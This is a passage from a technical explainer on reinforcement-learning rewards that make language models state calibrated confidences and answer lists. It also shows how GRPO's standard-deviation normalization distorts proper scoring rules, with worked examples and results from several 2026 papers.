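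Separating the two steps may also worsen calibration somewhat. Damani and colleagues trained a similar version with the squared error, starting from a model already trained for correctness. Its accuracy on HotpotQA matched RLCR's, but its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other.

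### Training for a list of fixed length

Sampling a single-answer model many times can produce a list, but a well-trained model tends to repeat the same answer. Its confidences in different answers can also be inconsistent, adding up to more than 1 when only one answer can be right. Damani and colleagues summed the average confidence that a model trained with RLCR gave each distinct answer to a question. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

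Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, instead train the model to write K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. If yᵢ is 1 when answer i is correct, the reward is

R = Σ yᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)².

A response with duplicate answers gets no reward. When only one answer can be correct, the model also loses the reward for proper formatting if its confidences add up to more than 1, which honest confidences never do.

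With honest confidences, an answer with probability pᵢ contributes

pᵢ(1 − 1/K) + pᵢ²/K

to the expected reward. This rises with pᵢ and doesn't depend on the other answers, so for a fixed K the best list consists of the K likeliest answers. Suppose a rash has four possible causes, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model must list three. The first three causes earn 0.70 on average. Replacing the third with the fourth would lower this to 0.62.

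If exactly one answer is correct, this list also has the highest coverage of any list of three, here 90%. If several answers can be correct together, the list with the most expected hits may not be the one most likely to contain a hit. Suppose answer A has a 0.6 probability of being correct, B has a 0.5 probability and is correct only when A is, and C is correct exactly when A is wrong. The list of two with the most expected hits is A and B, but it contains a correct answer only 60% of the time, while the list of A and C always contains one.

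### What multi-answer training changed

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on medical diagnosis, HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks. The table gives results for models rewarded only for hits. Adding the confidence term barely changed the number of correct answers.

| Task | Training and prompt | Average correct | First answer correct | Tokens used |
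|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis | One answer, then asked for three | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Diagnosis | Three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| HotpotQA | One answer, sampled three times | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| HotpotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Code | One answer, sampled three times | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Code | Three answers | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

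On diagnosis, the first answer in the longer list was less accurate. Most of that loss seems to come from the format, because the model trained on single answers also dropped to 42% when asked for three. The increase from 0.67 to 0.79 is a better measure of what the training added.

The units of the "average correct" figures are unclear, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gains. Puri and colleagues define the measure as the share of the K answers that are correct, but the code results exceed 1, so they must be counts of correct programs. The diagnosis result also looks like a count. If it were a share, 79% of all the diagnoses would be correct but only 42% of the first ones, so the second and third would have to be correct more than 97% of the time. But in a separate test with lists of two to five diagnoses, the figure fell from 0.78 to 0.62 as the lists grew,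 while Puri and colleagues describe the number of correct diagnoses as rising. Those figures must be shares, equivalent to about 1.6 and 3.1 correct diagnoses per list.

The code results have little to do with uncertainty. Programs count as different if their syntax differs, and in one example all three programs count digits correctly. The baseline was also weak. After single-answer training, the model's first program was correct 29% of the time, compared with 34% for the untrained model when asked for three programs.

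### Confidence in the whole list

A user may also want to know how likely the list is to contain a correct answer. If only one answer can be correct, this is the sum of the confidences. If several can, Puri and colleagues estimate it as

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_K).

This formula treats the answers as independent. In the example with A and B, honest confidences of 0.6 and 0.5 give an estimate of 80%, but the true probability is 60%. Honest confidence in each answer therefore doesn't always determine confidence in the whole list.

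On the diagnosis data, adding the confidence term to multi-answer training reduced the calibration error for the whole list from 0.13 to 0.02. The error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 on code, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 on HotpotQA. The three answers on HotpotQA included the correct one only 27% of the time, but their confidences tended to add up to 1, as if the list were complete. The first answer's calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR.

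Puri and colleagues attribute this to a tendency that the model already had and that training did not remove. The reward may also have contributed, because it divides the squared errors by K. Stating 0.5 for an answer with a probability of 0.2 loses 0.03 points in a list of three, compared with 0.09 for a single answer. This weakens the incentive to correct each confidence, while each correct answer still earns a full point.

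### Letting the model choose the length

Three answers are too many for an easy question and may be too few for a hard one. But if the model could choose the number of answers, K, a reward that only counts hits would favour the longest possible list, as would any reward with no penalty for size.

The confidence term would make this worse. Suppose a model's only plausible answer has a probability of 0.5. Listing it alone gives an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If the model adds nine answers that are certainly wrong, each with a confidence of 0, the squared error is divided by ten and the expected reward rises to 0.475. Adding up the squared errors instead of averaging them removes this bonus, but listing any answer with a probability above zero would still raise the expected reward.

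A penalty of λ for each answer limits the length of the list. If the reward otherwise counts only hits, an answer with probability p of being correct contributes p − λ on average, so the model should include every answer whose probability is above λ. The resulting list is the equivalent of a density level set. If the reward also subtracts the squared error of each stated probability, an honestly reported answer contributes p² − λ on average, and the threshold becomes √λ. Under this second reward, a developer who wants a threshold of 20% should set λ to 0.04.

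Neither version holds coverage at a fixed level. The table shows four beliefs about a question with one correct answer, using an inclusion threshold of 10%.

| Probabilities | Answers listed | Coverage | Answers needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, and five of 0.01 | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, and two of 0.05 | 3 | 90% | 3 |
| 0.25, 0.15, and twelve of 0.05 | 2 | 40% | 12 |
| Twenty of 0.05 | 0 | 0% | 18 |

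The user can at least choose the threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) put a number t in the prompt and let the model answer or decline. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and declining earns nothing, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being correct is above t. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still below the highest threshold of 0.9. Applying the same reward to each item in a list would let the user set how likely an answer must be to be worth listing, but the user still couldn't control coverage.

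### Cutting the list at any level

If the model states a confidence for each answer, the user can choose how many answers to keep after the model has responded. When only one answer can be correct, the user can add answers from most to least likely until their confidences sum to the desired coverage. With confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two answers give 70% coverage and all three give 90%. A doctor who considers some conditions too dangerous to miss can instead keep every diagnosis above 5%.

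The squared error suits this use because it prepares the model for every possible threshold. Suppose a user keeps an answer only if its confidence q is at least t, and gains 1 − t if the answer is correct or loses t if it is wrong. Adding up this payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

∫₀^q (y − t) dt = yq − q²/2.

He and colleagues use this calculation to show that the RLCR reward is exactly twice the total. A model trained with it is in effect serving a user whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that, with any non-negative weighting of the thresholds, a model cannot gain reward by lying about its confidence or answering badly on purpose. A developer who expects users to choose high thresholds can therefore give those more weight.

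Cutting the list works only if the list is long enough and its confidences are fine-grained enough. No cut of the three answers above can reach 95%. In the RLCR model that He and colleagues tested, every confidence was a multiple of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.12 and 0.18 kept the same answers, and twenty diagnoses with a probability of 5% each would all have to be rounded to 0 or 10%. Puri and colleagues' examples include confidences such as 0.45 and 0.35, so confidences aren't always multiples of 0.1.

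Above all, the confidences must be accurate for the kind of question being asked. On the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, if a user kept answers until their confidences added up to 90%, the set would include the correct answer far less than 90% of the time. Calibrating on held-out questions could correct the average coverage, but the model would still have to tell hard questions from easy ones.

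### Coverage across samples

"Coverage" has another meaning in Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*. Their model reads a patient's hospital records and predicts the diagnoses, usually several, at the next visit. Each sampled response names one diagnosis, and its reward depends on the whole group of 16 samples. If c samples name the same correct diagnosis, each receives a reward of 1/c, while a sample with a wrong diagnosis receives zero. The group's total reward is therefore the number of distinct correct diagnoses it contains. The total is one if all 16 samples name the same correct diagnosis, and two if they split between two correct diagnoses.

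With an ordinary correctness reward, the samples became repetitive. After 100 training steps, a group contained 1.52 distinct correct diagnoses on average, compared with 2.89 under the new reward. Zhang and colleagues also combined several rankings into a list of 30 diagnoses and measured the share of the patient's actual diagnoses that the list contained. The share was 39.5% before reinforcement learning, 34.7% after training with the ordinary reward and 40.3% with the new one. It rose to 46.0% when they added a loss that trains the model on correct diagnoses missing from all its samples.

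The aim here is to include as many of the true diagnoses as possible in a list of fixed length. The model states no confidence, and a wrong diagnosis does no harm except to take a place that a correct one could have filled. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model that Zhang and colleagues had not trained on the records, included fewer of the true diagnoses in its top 30 (42.6%) but had a higher weighted F1 score, which also penalizes wrong diagnoses.

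The share of samples that name a diagnosis is also no substitute for a stated probability. If training uses each sample's own reward, and GRPO's rescaling is ignored, the shares settle where every diagnosis the samples name earns the same expected reward. For two diagnoses with probabilities of 90% and 30%, about three quarters of the samples would name the first. The split would be the same for probabilities of 30% and 10%, although a patient with those probabilities may well have neither condition.

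## What group-relative training does to a proper reward

The calculations so far assume that training finds the report with the highest expected reward. GRPO doesn't always find it, even when the reward is proper, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation before averaging over outcomes. All the answers in a group are scored against the same recorded outcome, and the standard deviation depends on that outcome, so the division changes how much each outcome counts.

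### A stated probability

Suppose a model states a probability q for an event whose true probability is p. The reward is −(q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Assume that each prompt has one recorded outcome and that the sampled values of q are close to their mean m. Assume also that training uses no clipping (a limit on the size of each update) and no KL term (a penalty for moving away from the starting model).

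Near m, raising q increases the reward at a rate of 2(1 − m) if the event happens and lowers it at a rate of 2m if it doesn't. Without the division, the expected push on q is

p × 2(1 − m) − (1 − p) × 2m = 2(p − m),

which is zero when m = p, as it should be. Now let s be the standard deviation of the sampled values of q. The standard deviation of the rewards is 2(1 − m)s if the event happens and 2ms if it doesn't. Dividing each rate by the matching standard deviation gives an expected push of

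p/s − (1 − p)/s = (2p − 1)/s.

The push no longer depends on m. If p is above one half, training keeps raising q towards 1, however high q already is, and if p is below one half, it lowers q towards 0.

For example, let p be 0.7 and let a group contain two answers, 0.68 and 0.72. The higher answer earns 0.024 more if the event happens and 0.056 less if it doesn't. These differences cancel on average, because 0.7 × 0.024 = 0.3 × 0.056. The division makes both differences the same size, so the higher answer becomes more likely because it scores better 70% of the time.

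The same happens with other smooth, strictly proper scores for a probability. Under all of them, a higher q gets a higher score if the event happens and a lower one if it doesn't. When the samples are close together, the division preserves only the direction of that difference, not its size.

### A 90% interval

At α = 0.1, the interval score subtracts the interval's width and 20 points per unit of any miss. The table shows how the reward changes when either end of the interval rises by one unit. The last column assumes the two ends vary independently across samples, with the same small standard deviation s.

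| Outcome | Raise the upper end | Raise the lower end | Standard deviation of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the interval | −1 | +1 | 1.41s |
| Above it | +19 | +1 | 19.03s |
| Below it | −1 | −19 | 19.03s |

Let t be the share of outcomes on each side of the interval. Without the division, the upper end stops moving when

19t − t = 1 − 2t,

so t is 5% and the interval covers 90%, as requested. With the division, the condition becomes

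(19t − t)/19.03 = (1 − 2t)/1.41,

so t is about 30%. A nominal 90% interval then covers only about 40% of outcomes. For a normal belief, it extends 0.53 standard deviations on each side of the mean instead of 1.645.

The interval score works because a miss pulls on the nearer end 19 times as hard as a hit. After the division, it pulls only about 1.4 times as hard. Changing α therefore has little effect on coverage. By the same calculation, a nominal 80% interval covers 38% and a nominal 99% interval covers 41%.

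The exact coverage depends on how the samples vary. If they share a centre and differ only in width, every miss favours the wider intervals by the same normalised amount as every hit favours the narrower ones, so coverage settles at 50% whatever level the developer chose.

### Where the division matters

The division does no harm when the reward differences are equal in size. For the ship in fog, the 60-pixel box earns 0.4 more IoU than the 100-pixel box if the ship is short and 0.4 less if it is long. Rescaling both differences doesn't change which box is better.

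Dividing by the standard deviation does more damage to rewards that penalize some errors more than others. For example, the detection reward that subtracts 1 for each missed object and 0.3 for each false box makes a box worth listing at any probability above 23%. If the sampled lists differ only in whether they include one doubtful box, the division makes the two penalties equal and raises the threshold to 50%. A mask reward meant to include every pixel with at least a 10% chance of being tumour would have the same problem if the sampled masks differed only in one doubtful patch. In a scene with hundreds of objects, other boxes also vary and account for most of the standard deviation, so the threshold stays close to the intended one.

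Normalizing by the group's standard deviation also distorts the model's confidence in its own answer less. With the RLCR reward, samples in one group can give different answers, some correct and some wrong. These differences in correctness account for most of the standard deviation, so it changes little with whether any one sample is correct, and the best confidence stays close to p. The problem returns when all the answers in a group are correct or all are wrong. With eight independent samples, this happens less than 1% of the time if each has a 50% chance of being correct, but about two thirds of the time if each has a 95% chance.

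In general, dividing the reward by a positive number that doesn't depend on the outcome leaves the best report unchanged. A developer can therefore drop the division, or divide by one standard deviation computed across a large batch of questions, which a single outcome barely affects.

### Experiments with chance outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested the effect. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own random probability of "yes", and trained a minimal model that could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. The reward was the log score. With ordinary GRPO, the model learned to state 99% for every category with a true probability above one half and 1% for every category below it, as the calculation predicts. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

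The size of the error also fits, since a model that always states 99% for the more likely outcome and is right 75% of the time should have a calibration error of 0.24. Choosing the more likely outcome doesn't require an honest probability, so accuracy was 75% with or without the division, and a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from real biology experiments. The model had to state the probability that reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells.

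| Training method | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, and PPO compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation. All four runs used clipping and a small KL term, so these didn't prevent the drift under GRPO and didn't cause it in the other runs. In the simulation, even very tight clipping barely changed the results. However, GRPO's reward on validation questions began to fall early in training, and the table shows a much later version of that model, so stopping early would have given a less extreme result.

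Their analysis also explains why the drift may start slowly. When the sampled probabilities are spread evenly from 1% to 99%, the normalised advantages are close to the correct ones. The bias appears as the samples cluster and grows as they move towards an extreme. Bereket and Leskovec suspect that the effect extends to strictly proper scores in general but leave a proof to later work. The small-spread calculation above supports this for smooth scores of a probability.

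Larger experiments confirm that a model can learn calibrated probabilities from single outcomes without the division. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. It removed both the division and the KL term, so only the scoring rule determined the reward. On 965 new questions, the calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the log score and to 0.057 with the squared error. The paper didn't train a version with the division, so this experiment doesn't measure the division's harm.

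A third proper score, Beta(8,8), helped much less, leaving an error of 0.095. It concentrates its penalties on probabilities near one half. Its formula penalizes a small error around 10% less than a thousandth as heavily as an equally large error around 50%. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many honest forecasts were probably in the range where this score barely penalizes small errors. The comparison used one training run per score, but the gap between Beta(8,8) and the others is large.

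Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found, in *GPU Forecasters*, that proper scores can differ in how much they improve calibration. Their model predicts how much faster a program will run on a graphics processor by assigning probabilities to eight ranges of speed-up. Its initial calibration error was 0.441. Training on whether the most likely range was correct lowered the error by 0.031. Adding the squared error lowered it by 0.106, but adding a score that accounts for the distance between ranges lowered it by only 0.025. One possible reason is that the distance-based penalties can be small compared with the one point awarded for the correct range. Putting all the probability on the range next to the true one loses a full point under their squared error but only 1/7 of a point under the distance-based score.

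Tan and colleagues also trained without the division, so the differences between their models can't come from it. They compared rewards that all favour the honest confidence but penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. For example, one reward gives c for a correct answer stated with confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under the squared error, either one lowers the expected reward by 0.04.

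As these penalties would suggest, models trained with rewards that penalized exaggeration less tended to be more overconfident, and a model rewarded only for correct answers was the most overconfident. The exception was one model on a set of mathematics problems, where many answers had an invalid format. A proper reward determines which report is best, but its shape still influences what a model reports after limited training.

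### Replacing the single outcome

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to state the probability that a team will win an American football game, given the situation on the field. A reward based on squared error against the final result made the model's calibration worse. They attribute this to the result of one game being a noisy substitute for a probability, and to training on the final number, which also made the written reasoning incoherent.

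They replaced the result with the share of past games that teams won from similar situations. They also either had the model answer directly, without reasoning, or excluded its reasoning from the training updates. When answering directly, a 7-billion-parameter model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much stronger model without this training. Its squared error was no lower than that of the stronger model or of a simple table of past results, so it improved on the stronger model in calibration but not in overall accuracy.

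Noise alone can't explain why calibration got worse. Noise slows learning, but it averages out if every outcome keeps its proper weight, and Turtel and colleagues' forecasters did learn from single outcomes. The new reward would also remove any distortion caused by dividing by the standard deviation. If the past win rate is r, every group is scored by −(q − r)², so the sample closest to r always gets the highest reward, and the division can't reverse that order. The improvement could therefore come from less noise, the removal of this distortion, or protecting the reasoning.

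Estimating a win rate requires many comparable cases. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that grouping similar situations adds estimation noise of its own. With 50 past games and a true rate of 70%, the estimate would typically be off by about six percentage points. Most photographs have only one recorded box, but a developer who collects several annotations per image could average the reward over them before dividing.

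Protecting the reasoning may help in other tasks too. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, a method that trains the reasoning and the stated confidence with separate advantages because the updates for accuracy and calibration can conflict.

### Scoring the samples together

For single numbers, *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* trains the spread of a model's samples instead of a stated probability or interval. It scores a group of K predictions x₁, …, x_K against the recorded number y with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the energy score in one dimension. As a reward, it is

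R = −(1/K) Σ |xᵢ − y| + (1/(2K²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

Each prediction's reward is then R minus what R would be without that prediction. Suppose the recorded number is 5 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 8. Under squared error, 8 is the worst of the three. Under the group reward, 8 and 4 each get 0.36 and 3 gets only 0.11, because 8 is the only prediction above the recorded number, while 3 adds little once 4 is included.

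The experiments covered the running time and memory use of computer programs and three properties of molecules. Before testing 90% intervals, the researchers applied the same correction to the variance of every method's predictions. The table shows the average gap between actual and nominal coverage over five datasets.

| Training | Gap from 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| Supervised | 15 percentage points |
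| Squared error for each prediction | 42 percentage points |
| Group reward | 3 percentage points |

The poor result for squared error is expected because that reward elicits the mean. The best policy under it gives the same number every time, so its samples have no spread. The group reward also produced more accurate averages than squared error on all three molecular properties.

These intervals were computed after a correction to the variance, so they don't show that the group reward alone produces honest spread. On one dataset, the running times of graphics programs, the uncorrected predictions had about a third of the supervised model's spread and a worse CRPS. The researchers attribute this to a few hard cases and note that the ranking reverses without the worst 2% of cases.

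They also keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it lets one setting work for targets on very different scales. The division could partly defeat the purpose of the group reward. For a large group of sampled boxes, the energy score in the ship example is 40 times the squared error of w, the share of boxes that are 100 pixels long. The right share is 0.4, but with the division w drifts to 0, and every box ends up 60 pixels long. The division may do less harm when the belief is smooth than when it has only two values, as here. Repeating the experiments without the division, and measuring coverage before any correction, would show how much the division matters.

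### Finding the cause of bad coverage

A model's coverage can be wrong because the reward favours the wrong report, because the training method distorts a proper reward, or because the model never samples the right report. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to know which one is present.

The developer can check the reward without training a model by computing the best report for a few simple beliefs. If the reward fails this check, better optimisation would bring the model closer to the wrong answer.

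The gradient is probably distorted if the reward passes that check but its average on held-out questions falls during training, as it did for GRPO in the gene experiment. Overfitting can also lower the held-out reward, so the clearest test is to repeat the run with only the division removed.

Too little exploration has a different symptom. The sampled answers barely differ, and the reward stops improving. Suppose an event has a probability of 90% and the model samples only 50% and 51%. Their expected squared errors differ by 0.008, while an answer of 90% would improve on 50% by 0.16. Without division by the group's standard deviation, such a group has very little effect on the model. This is the best argument for keeping some rescaling, and dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation does this with much less distortion.

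For numerical predictions, a useful measure of exploration is how often a group has answers on both sides of the recorded number. On the running-time dataset, this happened in 38% of groups with squared error and 54% with the group reward. Adding an entropy bonus to the squared error lowered the rank correlation between predicted and actual running times from 0.60 to 0.52, while the group reward raised it to 0.66. An entropy bonus rewards variety even on questions the model can answer exactly, so it doesn't make the spread of answers match the model's uncertainty.
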